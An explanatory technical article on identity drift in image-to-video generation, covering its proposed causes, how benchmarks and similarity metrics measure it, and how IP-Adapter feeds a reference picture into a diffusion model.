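# Identity consistency in image-to-video generation: adapters, memory and how reliable they are

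## What is identity drift, and why does it happen?

Image-to-video generation uses a neural network to turn a photograph or drawing into a few seconds of video that starts with that picture. The user usually adds a written prompt, such as "she turns to the window and smiles". Online shops use it to animate product photographs, studios to animate characters, and private users to animate family portraits.

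Image-to-video models often produce good-looking footage, but the likeness of a person or object tends not to last, a problem researchers call identity drift. A clip may open with the right woman and, a few seconds later, show a slightly different one with a narrower jaw and different eyes. Similarly, a ring may lose a stone, or a dog may become a different dog of roughly the same colour. The possible causes lie in how the models work, so this section explains that first.

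### From noise to a clip

Most current video generators are diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on a family of open video models from Alibaba, gives the recipe in its present form. The developers take a real video x₁ and pure random noise x₀, pick a number t between 0 and 1, and blend the two:

x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

The network receives the blend, the value of t and the prompt, and predicts the direction from noise to video, x₁ − x₀. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true directions. To make a new clip, the system starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the direction, and takes a small step in that direction. It repeats the prediction and step a few dozen times to produce a clean video.

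All of this happens on a compressed version of the video, because working on pixels directly would take too much computation. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses the video into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. Wan's autoencoder shrinks height and width eightfold and time fourfold, and keeps 16 numbers at each position in the grid. It compresses the first frame in space only. The main network, a transformer, then cuts the latent into tokens, each covering a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. A five-second clip of 81 frames at 832 × 480 becomes 32,760 tokens. A face 100 pixels wide covers about six by six tokens in each time slice of the latent, and those tokens have to hold all the details that identify the person.

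Tokens exchange information through attention. From each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query (what this token is looking for), a key (what it has to offer) and a value (the content it passes on). A token with query q gives every token j a weight according to how well q matches the key k_j, and then takes the weighted sum of the values v_j:

output = Σ_j w_j·v_j, with w_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

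Here d is the length of the lists. The weights add up to 1, so a token that puts more weight on the frames just before it has less left for the opening picture.

Many models denoise all frames of a clip together, and every token can attend to every other. Autoregressive video models instead generate the video piece by piece, conditioning each piece on the earlier ones. The keys and values of those earlier pieces are stored in the KV cache. These models can generate minutes of video, but they cannot correct a finished piece.

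An image-to-video system must also give the network the user's picture. Wan's developers pad the picture with blank frames to the length of the clip, compress the result, and stack it onto the noisy latent as extra channels, along with a mask that marks which frame is given and which frames the network must fill in. *K2V* (2026) describes the same procedure for the later Wan2.2 and adds that the pipeline attaches the picture afresh at every denoising step. *HARU* (2026) describes a different method, in which the encoded picture occupies the first slice of the video latent. Some models also supply the picture by a second route. Wan passes it through CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and feeds the resulting summary into the transformer by attention. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) likewise uses one pathway for exact appearance and another for the general content of the image.

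A summary of that kind is an embedding, a list of numbers by which a network represents an image, so that similar images get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings a and b point in the same direction. It is calculated as a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖) and has a maximum of 1. Which images count as similar depends on what the network learned. A face recogniser such as ArcFace gives similar embeddings to two photographs of one person and dissimilar embeddings to photographs of different people. DINO, a general-purpose image network, is used for dogs, toys and backpacks. The two most common scores in this field are face similarity, which is the cosine similarity between face-recognition embeddings of the reference picture and of the generated frames, and DINO-I, which is the same comparison with DINO embeddings.

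### What counts as drift

Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Custom Forcing*, define identity drift as a decline in s(t) as the video runs, where s(t) is the similarity between the subject at time t and the user's own pictures of it. Their tests included SkyReels-V2, an autoregressive image-to-video model, which generated 30-second videos starting from a picture of the subject. Over 100 such videos of animals and objects, the DINO-I similarity score averaged 0.552 in the first third and 0.307 in the last.

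This definition compares the subject with a fixed picture outside the video, which separates drift from temporal inconsistency. Temporal consistency compares frames with one another, so it can stay high while the subject slowly turns into a generic member of its category. The same experiments show how weakly the two are related. Given a prompt and no picture, the base model that Ok and colleagues built on produced an arbitrary dog or backpack, but scored 0.924 for the subject's consistency from frame to frame. Their full method, which does show the right dog, scored 0.928. On DINO-I, the base model scored 0.163 and the full method 0.635.

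Smoothness between frames can even contribute to drift. If a face is already slightly wrong in one frame, a next frame that matches it will be wrong too. In *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason why rewarding a model for frame-to-frame smoothness did little to improve the likeness of its faces.

Flicker, a rapid jitter of brightness or texture, is also a separate fault, and it can leave the average likeness unchanged. Loss of picture quality is separate too, although many papers on long videos use "drift" alone to mean that footage becomes oversaturated and loses texture. Quality loss and identity drift often occur together, since a smeared face is hard to recognise, but identity can also fail completely with no loss of quality, as when a sharp, well-lit face belongs to a stranger. Xu, Liu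 and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Vera* that a video can seem consistent because clothing, hair and build hold steady, even while the small region that tells viewers who the person is changes.

### A neighbouring task

Much of the evidence on drift comes from reference-to-video generation, also called subject-to-video or subject-driven generation. The user supplies one or more pictures of a subject, and the model makes a new video with that subject in it. The pictures don't have to appear as frames in the video. For example, if the user supplies a passport photograph and the prompt "riding a horse", a reference-to-video model should begin the clip with the person on horseback, whereas an image-to-video model would begin it with the passport photograph itself.

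An image-to-video clip starts with nearly full likeness and may then lose it. A reference-to-video clip can have a poor likeness from the first frame that gets no worse, which is not drift. It can also have the opposite fault, copy-paste, in which the model reproduces the reference itself when the prompt calls for something else. *Aura* (2026) names frozen poses and leaked backgrounds as typical signs. *Slot-ID* (2026) describes a variant called pose locking, in which the figure half performs the requested action while its body stays tied to the posture in the photograph, and ends up contorted. Once a video is under way, however, both kinds of model have to maintain a given appearance, so findings about how one does this are at least suggestive about the other.

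### Four proposed causes

Researchers have proposed four compatible explanations for identity drift. Much of the evidence for them comes from experiments that measured something other than identity.

One cause of identity drift is missing views. A photograph shows one side of its subject, so when the head turns or the camera moves, the model has to make up the rest. Wu, Mishra and colleagues (2026), who work with product footage, argue in *ConsID-Gen* that drift starts with these missing views; in one of their examples, glass objects gradually lose their rigid shape and seem to merge. What the model makes up can look convincing. *KVeil* (2026), a method for protecting people's videos from being copied by generators, reports that when the identity information in the reference is unreliable, the model still produces smooth, well-formed faces, but they are unrelated to the person. Training practice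 may make drift worse. Wan's developers found that their model learned poorly from clips whose later frames differed much from the first, so they kept only clips above a similarity threshold, which presumably left the model with fewer examples of subjects turning all the way around.

If drift comes from views missing in the source photograph, the likeness should hold while the subject faces the camera and break when an unseen side comes into view. It can be unclear whether an invented profile is wrong, because it may not match the real person but still be consistent with the photograph.

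Exposure bias is the most detailed explanation researchers have developed, chiefly for autoregressive models. *BAgger* (2025) describes a mismatch between training, where the model continues real footage, and run time, where it must continue its own imperfect output. A small error in one piece becomes part of the input for the next. If every piece adds an error of size ε and all later pieces inherit it, the total error over K pieces can grow in proportion to K², since the sum 1 + 2 + … + K is about K²/2.

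In *Clean Forcing*, Wang, Shin and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect experimentally. They took one noisy piece of video and ran the same frozen network on it twice, once with a clean history and once with a history that the model had generated itself. Since nothing else differed, the gap between the two predictions is the error that the generated history causes. About 95 per cent of that gap recurred whatever random noise they used, so the error is mostly systematic. When they trained a small add-on to cancel it, most of the decline in picture quality over 50-second videos disappeared. This is strong evidence that exposure bias exists and does damage. But they measured picture quality in text-to-video clips with no particular subject to preserve, so it is an inference that exposure bias also changes faces.

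Training the model on its own output is only a partial remedy. According to *Rolling Forcing* (2025), severe errors still build up once a video runs longer than the length used in training.

Models that denoise the whole clip at once have no generated history of this kind, but Shen and colleagues stretch the term to cover them. They use it for the mismatch between the noisy versions of real videos that the network is trained on and the partly denoised states it produces during generation. This mismatch is real, but its errors accumulate over denoising steps, so it does not by itself explain why the last frame of a clip should be worse than the second.

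The prompt may also contribute to drift. A user who uploads a picture of a particular terrier will probably type "a dog trotting down a forest trail", which could describe any dog. Ok and colleagues argue that the text therefore keeps pulling the subject towards a typical member of its category. They also measured this pull, and in two of their sample videos, both subjects had turned generic by the 21-second mark. The same can happen with people. *Slot-ID* reports that an earlier method, ConsisID, tended to ignore the person in the reference and move towards a generic face suggested by the prompt. The prompt cannot be the only cause, because the typical dog or face comes from the training data, and the unrelated faces in *KVeil* appeared even when the text was disrupted as well. Still, if vague prompts contribute to drift, precise ones should help. *Chronos* (2026) uses a language model to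 extract a short description of the person from the reference pictures, then includes more or less of it in the prompt depending on how risky the scene looks. The risks it names are difficult camera angles, distant framing and occlusion.

The last possible cause is compression. Wan compresses each block of 8 by 8 pixels in the first frame from 192 numbers to 16. In later frames, it uses 16 numbers to represent the same block across four successive frames, or 768 numbers, though the loss is smaller than the ratio suggests because successive frames are so similar. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *GRACE* that "the decoder cannot restore what never reached the latent". When they compressed video even more heavily, they gave the decoder direct access to the user's first frame so that it could recover some of the detail.

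A face can lose much of its likeness at this stage, even with no generation involved. In *InsightTok*, Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026) encoded and decoded images at 512 × 512 pixels with eleven compressors and compared the faces before and after. Average face similarity ranged from 0.19 to 0.36, and from 0.08 to 0.16 for small faces. These were still-image compressors that round every position to an entry in a fixed list, which is harsher than what Wan's autoencoder does, so the figures do not carry over to video models, though small faces probably fare worst there too. *TokBench* (2025), which supplied the test, also covers video compressors and treats such scores as a ceiling on what any generator that uses the compressor could achieve. The CLIP summary on the second route loses detail in a different way. According to Wu and colleagues, features of this type capture what an object is much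 better than its fine structure.

Any loss from compression should appear almost from the start and depend on the size of the face in the frame. Compression doesn't explain a continuing decline, unless someone extends a video by feeding its last frame back in as a new first frame. Each round would then add a little more loss.

Ordinary training does little to correct any of this, because the loss barely changes when the person's identity does. In *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 64 real videos, swapped in faces that resembled the original to varying degrees, and measured how far the latent moved in the face region. Face similarity varied by more than 0.75 across the swaps, but the average latent error varied by less than 0.05. Even a mild blur produced errors of about 0.15, at least as large as those from a visible change of person. Face swapping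 is an extreme case because only the identity changes, but Xu and colleagues see the same imbalance in ordinary training, where background, clothing and body fill most of the frame and so dominate the loss.

### Slow decline and sudden change

Exposure bias and the pull of the prompt both suggest gradual drift, since each acts a little at every step. Missing views suggest a sudden change when the head turns. The shape of the drift curve therefore indicates the cause to some extent, but there are complications.

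Accumulated error can cause sudden changes as well as gradual ones. *Helios* (2026) tracked colour and aesthetic scores through long generated videos and found that the ones that went bad followed the same course as the good ones for a while, then shifted sharply and stayed unstable. A sudden change therefore doesn't prove that a view was missing. Shen and colleagues say exposure bias causes both the slow drift towards an "average face" and the jumps at occlusions and extreme poses.

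Whether a face recovers is a better clue to the cause of drift than how fast it changes. If the model had to invent a profile but still has access to the photograph, the right face should return when the head turns back. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (2026) proposes two measures that would detect this recovery. Endpoint drift compares the end of a subject's appearance with its beginning, and worst-frame drift records the largest deviation along the way. A face that changes mid-turn and then recovers scores badly only on worst-frame drift. In an autoregressive model, though, later parts of the video build on the invented profile, so a temporary error can become permanent. The drift then results from missing views and exposure bias together.

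Occlusion deserves more attention than it gets because, unlike a head turn, it doesn't bring a new side of the subject into view. When a hand passes in front of a face and moves away, the original photograph already shows everything the model needs to generate the face again. If the face then looks like a different person's, missing views cannot be the reason.

### Missing information or lost information

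The four explanations reflect a disagreement about what kind of problem drift is. Wu and colleagues think the model lacks information, because one view doesn't fully determine what the subject looks like, so the solution is to provide more views. Shen and colleagues think the model fails to keep information it already has. They write that the identity is "already fully encoded in the first frame" and conclude that the solution is better training and that further identity inputs are redundant.

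A photograph does not fully specify a subject's appearance. It does not show the back of a ring, and the autoencoder may lose the details of a distant face. Yet some of the clearest cases of drift involve information that was in the picture. *EditYourself* (2026), a system for editing footage of people talking, processes long videos in blocks. When its developers removed the reference tokens, only the first and last blocks could draw directly on the first frame, and a man grew a beard within 72 frames. With a reference crop of his face restored, he kept his original appearance. In sections generated entirely from noise, the crop covered only his lower face, which stayed consistent, while his hair, his eyebrows and the curtains behind him changed somewhat.

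Loss of access is thus enough to cause drift, but it isn't necessary, since an ordinary image-to-video model receives its picture at every denoising step and still drifts. The hardest result for both camps to explain comes from Ok and colleagues, who in one set-up kept five photographs of the subject in the KV cache for the whole video. The model had several views and could attend to all of them when generating each new piece, yet DINO-I still fell from 0.58 to 0.42 over two minutes.

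## How is identity drift measured?

Ok and colleagues measured that two-minute decline with one image network, DINO, and averaged its scores. Another network, or another way of combining the scores, could have made the decline look steeper or hidden it. Published scores differ in which network they use, how they combine results across frames, and what they compare the frames with.

### Face similarity

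For people, the usual measure is face similarity. Software finds the face in a generated frame, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and passes it to a face recogniser, which returns an embedding. The reference picture goes through the same steps. With A for detection and alignment and E for the recogniser, *Infinite-ID* (2024) defines the score for a generated image x and a reference r as

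face similarity = cos(E(A(x)), E(A(r)))

For a video, researchers average the face-similarity scores over frames. *Stand-In* (Xue, Duan and colleagues, 2025), for example, averages over all the faces that a detector finds in the generated frames. The recogniser is often ArcFace or CurricularFace, a similar network whose training increasingly emphasises hard cases.

The score therefore depends mainly on the face and very little on clothes or scenery. But a recogniser only needs enough detail to tell people apart, and according to *Meta-LoRA* (2025), its embeddings tend to lack some of the finer details of a face, so a missing mole may barely lower the score. The embeddings also shift with pose and gaze, so a generated face looking in the same direction as the reference photograph scores higher than an equally good likeness looking elsewhere. *Meta-LoRA* addresses this with R-FaceSim, which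 leaves out the picture the generator received and compares the output with other real photographs of the person.

### How to read a score of 0.6

Strangers usually have a face similarity near 0, and two genuine photographs of one person score well below 1, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60 per cent of the likeness has survived. MultiID-Bench, a test for image generators, provides a useful baseline because it pairs each reference photograph with a second real photograph of the same person. *AnyPhoto* (Yuan, 2026) reports an average similarity of 0.521 between the two in the single-person part of the test.

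A generated face that scores 0.6 is thus closer to the reference than another real photograph typically is, perhaps because the likeness is good, the pose was copied, or both. A face that scores 0.45 may still be a fair likeness from a different angle. This yardstick is only a rough guide, since a different recogniser or more similar photographs would change it, but it helps interpret other results. The 17 methods that Xue and colleagues compared scored from 0.180 to 0.724, five of them above 0.521. The image compressors in *InsightTok* scored 0.19 to 0.36, so they seem to lose more of a face's likeness than a change of photograph does.

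The first frame of an image-to-video clip is the reference picture, so the similarity score starts close to 1 and falls as soon as the person moves, as it would in real footage. A fall from 1 to 0.6 therefore does not by itself prove drift. Real footage of someone making the same movement would show how much the score falls from movement alone.

### Likeness or copying

The second photograph in MultiID-Bench also makes it possible to measure copy-paste. Each similarity converts to an angle, θ = arccos(similarity). If g is the generated face, r the reference and t the other real photograph (the target), the published scores fit the formula

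copy-paste = (θ_gt − θ_gr) / θ_tr

A generator would score 1 for returning the reference itself and −1 for producing the target. The image generator InstantID produced faces with a similarity of 0.734 to the reference and 0.464 to the target. Those similarities correspond to angles of 42.8° and 62.4°, and the two real photographs are 58.6° apart. The formula gives 0.33, and Yuan reports 0.337.

Another generator, WithAnyone, had almost the same similarity to the target, 0.460, but only 0.578 to the reference, and a copy-paste score of 0.144. InstantID's much higher score on ordinary face similarity apparently came from reproducing the reference, because the two generators scored about the same against the target, a photograph that neither had received.

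Likeness to the target is also not enough on its own, because a copied reference face can score well. Pasting in the reference face unchanged would score 0.521 against the target, higher than any of the 16 generators in Yuan's single-person comparison. An early version of AnyPhoto copied reference faces too closely. In scenes with three or four people, it scored 0.821 against the references and 0.486 against the targets, but when the prompt called for line art, the faces looked pasted into the drawing. The finished version scored lower on both likeness measures, at 0.587 and 0.424, while its copy-paste score fell from 0.483 to 0.186.

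A face that resembles neither the reference nor the target photograph gets a copy-paste score of about 0, so the ranking leaves out generators whose faces resemble the target too little. MultiID-Bench covers only still images, but ordinary reference similarity has the same weakness in video, where *Beyond Copy-Paste* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that it correlated only weakly with human preferences.

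### Objects and animals

A face recogniser is no use for a ring or a terrier, so researchers turn to DINO-I and CLIP-I. With φ for the image network, r₁ to r_N for the reference pictures and x₁ to x_T for the frames, both have the form

score = (1 / NT) Σ_n Σ_t cos(φ(r_n), φ(x_t))

DINO-I uses DINO as φ, and CLIP-I uses CLIP. Scores with the same name are not necessarily comparable, because *ConsistentID* (2024) defines CLIP-I over generated and real images, whereas *Infinite-ID* applies it only to aligned faces.

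Many papers feed whole frames into these networks. Yuan, He and colleagues (2025) object in *OpenS2V-Nexus* that this mixes the background into the score. A toy photographed on a white table scores lower when the prompt puts it in a forest, even if the toy is reproduced perfectly. Cropping each frame to the subject removes most of this problem.

In *ID-Sim*, Chae, Kolkin and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive the networks' similarity scores are to identity, background and lighting. They took 100 objects photographed from many sides, used image-editing models to change each of these properties by degrees, and estimated how far each score fell per unit of change. CLIP was among the measures least sensitive to identity. The score from DINOv3, a recent version of DINO, changed little with new viewpoints and lighting but more with a new background.

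DINO and CLIP scores can also disagree about the same videos, as they did for a video model called Phantom in the tests for *AnyID* (2026). The researchers guess that Phantom gives its subjects a slight style of its own, changing their fine texture in ways that CLIP registers and DINO does not. This is somewhat at odds with CLIP's poor sensitivity to identity in the other experiment, and neither result establishes which score to trust for a given object.

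### A measure built for identity

Chae and colleagues designed ID-Sim to respond to differences in identity and as little as possible to anything else. They define visual identity as an object's intrinsic properties, such as shape, texture and colour. By this definition, two identical screwdrivers from a factory share an identity, and painting a chair changes its identity.

They started from DINOv3, kept its weights fixed, and trained small add-on modules on 10,000 triplets of images. Each triplet has an anchor, a second picture of the same object in other circumstances, and a picture of a different object, often a very similar one. Image-editing models made some of the pictures, either by changing the scene around an object or by altering the object's details. The main training loss is

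L = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ_i exp(s_i⁻)) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and its match, and s_i⁻ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and the i-th non-match, both divided by a constant. The loss falls when the match moves closer to the anchor and the non-matches move away. A second loss applies the same principle to small patches of the images, so that local details count. The distance between two images x and y is then 1 − cos(f(x), f(y)), where f is the trained network.

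ID-Sim outperformed all seven rival measures, including CLIP and DINOv3, in 48 of 49 test set-ups. The seven test sets included household objects, clothing, pets and cattle seen from the air, but none was built around human faces, and all consisted of still images. ID-Sim is also slightly more sensitive to lighting than DINOv3 because it takes colour into account. If a frame contains several subjects, someone has to specify which one to compare.

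An alternative is to show two pictures to a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, and ask whether the object is the same. Chae and colleagues tried this on Subjects2k, a set of about 2,000 examples that people had labelled as same or different. They scored each measure by average precision, which reaches 1 when every true match ranks above every non-match. ID-Sim got 0.41, Gemini 0.34, GPT-5 0.32 and GPT-4o 0.29. These scores are low, so none of the measures tested can reliably detect small differences between similar objects.

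On DreamBench++, where people had rated generated images for likeness, GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.748 with the human ratings when it was given the benchmark's detailed instructions, compared with 0.697 for ID-Sim. GPT-5's correlation was only 0.355 with a plainer prompt about identity. Chae and colleagues cite this drop as evidence that such judges are sensitive to wording, but the model changed too, and Gemini reached 0.70 with the plainer prompt. Anyone who uses a vision-language model as a judge should at least report the model and instructions, and run it more than once because its answers vary between runs.

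### What an average hides

Most of these measures end in an average over frames, which is a poor way to detect drift. Consider two clips of five frames each, with invented face similarities:

- Clip A: 0.80, 0.78, 0.35, 0.76, 0.79. Average 0.696.
- Clip B: 0.80, 0.74, 0.69, 0.64, 0.58. Average 0.690.

The averages are nearly equal. In clip A, the right person disappears once and comes back, perhaps because a hand passed in front of the face. In clip B, the person's identity drifts steadily, and the drift would probably get worse in a longer clip.

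An average can even rise as a face deteriorates. Xue and colleagues average only over frames in which the detector finds a face, and so does OpenS2V-Eval, the benchmark in *OpenS2V-Nexus*. If the face in the third frame of clip A became so smeared that the detector missed it, that frame would be excluded and the average would rise from 0.696 to 0.783.

*MultiHuman-Testbench* (2025), a test for still images of several people, avoids this by pairing reference faces with generated faces and counting any unmatched reference as 0. Under that rule, clip A with its smeared frame would score 0.626. In video, the rule would be too harsh when a person turns away as prompted. Reporting the share of frames with a detectable face alongside the average would be safer.

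### Comparing frames with one another

VBench, a general benchmark for video generators, includes a score called subject consistency. If d_t is the DINO embedding of frame t, scaled to length 1, the score is

subject consistency = 1/(T − 1) Σ_{t=2..T} ½ (d₁·d_t + d_{t−1}·d_t)

The formula compares each frame with the first frame and with the one just before it. In an image-to-video clip, the first frame is the user's picture, so half of the score measures similarity to the reference. In a reference-to-video clip, the score doesn't use the picture, so a clip that shows the wrong dog throughout can score very well, as Ok and colleagues' base model did with 0.924.

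The embeddings also describe the whole frame, so a steady background keeps the score higher when the subject changes. If nothing moves, all the embeddings are the same and the score is 1, the maximum. A model can therefore raise its subject consistency score by making people move less.

### Following each subject

Zhang, Zhu and Chen developed an alternative called DynSC-Eval in *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation*. Their software detects the subjects in a video, tracks each one for as long as it is visible, and includes those that enter late. It cuts the subject out of every frame and computes a DINOv3 embedding f_t of the cut-out. The average of the first four usable embeddings, rescaled to length 1, serves as the subject's reference, f_ref. The last four give f_end in the same way. Then

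endpoint drift = 1 − f_ref·f_end

mean reference drift = average over t of (1 − f_ref·f_t)

worst-frame drift = maximum over t of (1 − f_ref·f_t)

Each measure is an average over all subjects tracked for at least 16 frames, and lower is better. For the two invented clips, with the photograph as the reference and single frames in place of groups of four, mean reference drift is 0.304 for clip A and 0.310 for clip B, so the mean still barely distinguishes them. Endpoint drift is 0.21 for A and 0.42 for B, reflecting B's steady decline. Worst-frame drift is 0.65 for A and 0.42 for B, reflecting A's lapse.

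Three further measures concern short-term faults. Mean adjacent drift is the average distance between neighbouring moments. Spike rate is the fraction of subjects that appear from nowhere, vanish or suddenly change shape at least once. The third measure is the number of these abrupt events per 100 seconds of tracked subject.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the measures on artificial videos with known faults. Twenty geometric shapes crossed the screen over 30 seconds, each for about 10 seconds. The researchers gave up to half of the shapes either brief faults (a shape turned into a star for half a second, or popped in or out of view) or gradual ones (a circle slowly became a triangle). When half the shapes had brief faults, the spike rate was exactly 0.5, while endpoint drift rose only from 0.096 to 0.107. When half changed gradually, endpoint drift rose to 0.250 and the spike rate stayed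 at 0.017. VBench's subject consistency hardly changed, even when both kinds of fault were present. Flat shapes are much easier to track than people in a crowd, so the test shows only that the measures work under good conditions.

They then generated videos from 100 prompts about animals, pedestrians, football and driving:

| Model | Length | Spike rate | Adjacent drift | Endpoint drift | Mean reference drift | Worst-frame drift | VBench subject consistency |
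|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video-2B | 5 s | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.367 | 0.348 | 0.547 | 84.58 |
| Wan-2.1-1.3B | 5 s | 0.253 | 0.176 | 0.338 | 0.272 | 0.504 | 88.09 |
| SANA-2B | 5 s | 0.193 | 0.122 | 0.304 | 0.208 | 0.411 | 94.10 |
| Wan-2.1-14B | 5 s | 0.196 | 0.151 | 0.307 | 0.241 | 0.456 | 92.63 |
| HunyuanVideo-13B | 5 s | 0.258 | 0.158 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.471 | 91.14 |
| MiniMax H3 | 5 s | 0.138 | 0.096 | 0.267 | 0.193 | 0.404 | 94.65 |
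| Seedance 2.0 | 5 s | 0.132 | 0.101 | 0.252 | 0.184 | 0.401 | 93.92 |
| Kling 3.0 | 5 s | 0.141 | 0.108 | 0.249 | 0.185 | 0.401 | 94.52 |
| MiniMax H3 | 15 s | 0.191 | 0.107 | 0.334 | 0.233 | 0.488 | 92.73 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 15 s | 0.163 | 0.107 | 0.331 | 0.230 | 0.475 | 92.07 |
| Kling 3.0 | 15 s | 0.169 | 0.101 | 0.300 | 0.224 | 0.466 | 93.56 |
| LongLive | 60 s | 0.465 | 0.124 | 0.450 | 0.309 | 0.599 | 97.98 |
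| Helios | 60 s | 0.287 | 0.141 | 0.370 | 0.275 | 0.508 | 94.33 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 60 s | 0.335 | 0.142 | 0.476 | 0.317 | 0.640 | 94.16 |

LongLive has the best VBench score in the table but also the highest spike rate, with nearly half of its subjects showing at least one abrupt fault. It also had the least motion of any model by VBench's measure, which may have helped its score. SANA-2B scores as well as the commercial models on VBench but worse on all six of the new measures.

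The three commercial models also show why comparing neighbouring frames is not enough. When their videos grew from 5 to 15 seconds, average endpoint drift rose by 25.7 per cent and adjacent drift by only 3.0 per cent. Worst-frame drift rose by 18.5 per cent, though some rise was to be expected because a longer clip has more frames that could be bad.

The table has no row for real footage, so it is unclear how much endpoint drift comes from animals and players turning round. The drift measures also use a subject's first appearance as the reference. In image-to-video, this works well for anything in the opening picture, but a subject that is wrong from the start can score perfectly. If the tracker loses someone behind a pillar and treats them as a new person when they reappear, the measures never compare the two appearances.

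Zhang and colleagues also used four of the measures as a training reward for models that generate driving videos. Across all six measures, faults fell by an average of 13.82 per cent for Wan-2.1-1.3B and 5.66 per cent for SANA-2B. Endpoint drift fell from 0.559 to 0.509 in a version of Wan that makes 30-second videos, but only from 0.317 to 0.307 in ReSim, an image-to-video model. The reward didn't include endpoint drift, but it did include two closely related measures, mean reference drift and worst-frame drift.

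When rewarded only for short-term consistency, the model learned to slow things down, and its score on VBench's dynamic degree, which measures how much moves, fell from 92 to 85. Rewarding only long-term consistency preserved motion but raised the spike rate from 0.256 to 0.269. Combining the two rewards lowered the spike rate to 0.222 and kept dynamic degree at 92.

### OpenS2V-Eval

OpenS2V-Eval combines several measures into one ranking of reference-to-video models. It has 180 test cases, each with a prompt and up to three reference pictures. Eighty use real pictures and 100 use synthetic ones. They fall into seven categories: single faces, single bodies, single objects or animals, several of each, and people together with objects. Yuan and colleagues generated one video per case and model, and sampled 32 frames from each for every score except motion. The total in version 1.0 is a weighted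 sum:

| Component | What it measures | Weight, all subjects | Weight, people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceSim | CurricularFace similarity | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| NexusScore | Likeness of the cropped subject to the reference | 0.20 | – |
| NaturalScore | GPT-4o's rating of how natural the frames look | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GmeScore | Match with the prompt | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Aesthetics | Visual appeal | 0.12 | 0.15 |
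| Motion | Amount of movement | 0.12 | 0.15 |

NexusScore uses a detector to find the subject in each frame and averages over the frames where it succeeds, so a model could score well with one good frame and many bad ones. To correct this, Yuan and colleagues describe dividing the average by the number of frames with a detection. Taken literally, that makes the problem worse, because a similarity of 0.7 in all 32 frames would give a score of 0.022, while the same similarity in only 16 frames would give 0.044.

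NaturalScore is meant to catch copy-paste, and VideoMaker's results show why a benchmark needs such a measure. Among the models tested on people in 2025, VideoMaker had by far the highest FaceSim (76.45 per cent) and the lowest NaturalScore (47.08 per cent). Its clips were also only two seconds long, which left little time for drift. Two commercial models had the highest total scores, Hailuo for people (60.20 per cent) and Kling 1.6 for all subjects (54.46 per cent).

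Version 1.1 adds a score for smooth motion. On the OpenS2V Team's undated *OpenS2V-Eval-1.1 Leaderboard*, an entry from the RefAlign team has 60.42 per cent for all subjects, with a FaceSim of 55.23. The top entry for people has a total of 65.78 per cent. Its face, text, motion and aesthetics scores are the same as VACE-14B's in 2025, when that model's total was 58.57, and its NaturalScore is lower. The higher total therefore reflects the new scoring, and totals from the two versions are not comparable.

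An entry whose figures closely match Hailuo's is just behind the leader, at 65.26 per cent. It has almost three times as much motion as the leader (31.8 against 11.76 per cent). The leader is clearly ahead only in face similarity, which is presumably easier to maintain when little moves.

Neither version of the benchmark scores change over time, although Yuan and colleagues saw likeness fade in videos they inspected, including one in which the diamond in a ring gradually disappeared.

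## How does IP-Adapter work, and what can it keep stable in a video?

Many methods for keeping a subject steady give the generator the reference picture alongside the prompt. They often do this with an adapter, a small trained module that feeds extra input into a model whose own weights stay fixed. *IP-Adapter* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for these modules. Its adapter was designed for still images and was meant to let Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that took only text, accept a picture as well.

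Some earlier methods retrained the whole model on image embeddings, which needed a lot of computing power and largely destroyed its ability to follow text. Others converted the picture into a few extra "words" and appended them to the prompt, but the results resembled the picture only loosely. Ye and colleagues blamed this on the attention layers, because the weights that compute keys and values had been trained on text and could lose information specific to images.

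### A second attention for the picture

Stable Diffusion takes in the prompt through cross-attention, in which the queries come from the image under construction and the keys and values come from the words. IP-Adapter leaves these layers as they are and adds a second one beside each:

1. A frozen CLIP encoder summarises the reference picture in one embedding.
2. A small trained network turns that embedding into four tokens of the same length as the text tokens.
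3. At each of the model's 16 cross-attention layers, new trained matrices compute keys and values from the four tokens.
4. Each position in the image attends to the words and to the four image tokens separately, using the same query for both. The layer then adds the two results.

The output of each layer is therefore

Z = Attention(Q, K_text, V_text) + λ·Attention(Q, K_image, V_image)

where λ is a number that the user can set. The weights in each attention sum to 1 separately, so a long prompt cannot crowd out the picture.

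Only the small network and the new matrices are trained. Together they have about 22 million parameters, compared with 860 million or more in the fully retrained models. Ye and colleagues trained them on about 10 million captioned pictures. The task was ordinary denoising, with each picture's caption and CLIP tokens as extra inputs. They sometimes left out the caption, the tokens or both, so that the finished model could work with a caption or a picture alone.

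In the main test, Ye and colleagues generated four images from each of 5,000 photographs. IP-Adapter's average CLIP-I score was 0.828, compared with 0.736 for the best earlier adapter and 0.810 for a retrained model with 870 million parameters. The best model trained from scratch scored 0.858. But CLIP-I uses a close relative of the network that supplies the adapter's input, so the test was unlikely to reveal what CLIP misses. Ye and colleagues say the adapter matches content and style but cannot make images "highly consistent with the subject".

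### What λ does

Suppose that at one position the text attention outputs (0.8, 0.2) and the image attention outputs (0.2, 0.9). In this simplified example, the first number represents the forest in the prompt and the second represents the red coat in the reference picture. Real outputs have hundreds of numbers, which don't have such clear individual meanings.

| λ | Calculation | Z |
|---|---|---|
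| 0 | (0.8, 0.2) + 0 · (0.2, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| 0.5 | (0.8, 0.2) + (0.1, 0.45) | (0.9, 0.65) |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) + (0.2, 0.9) | (1.0, 1.1) |

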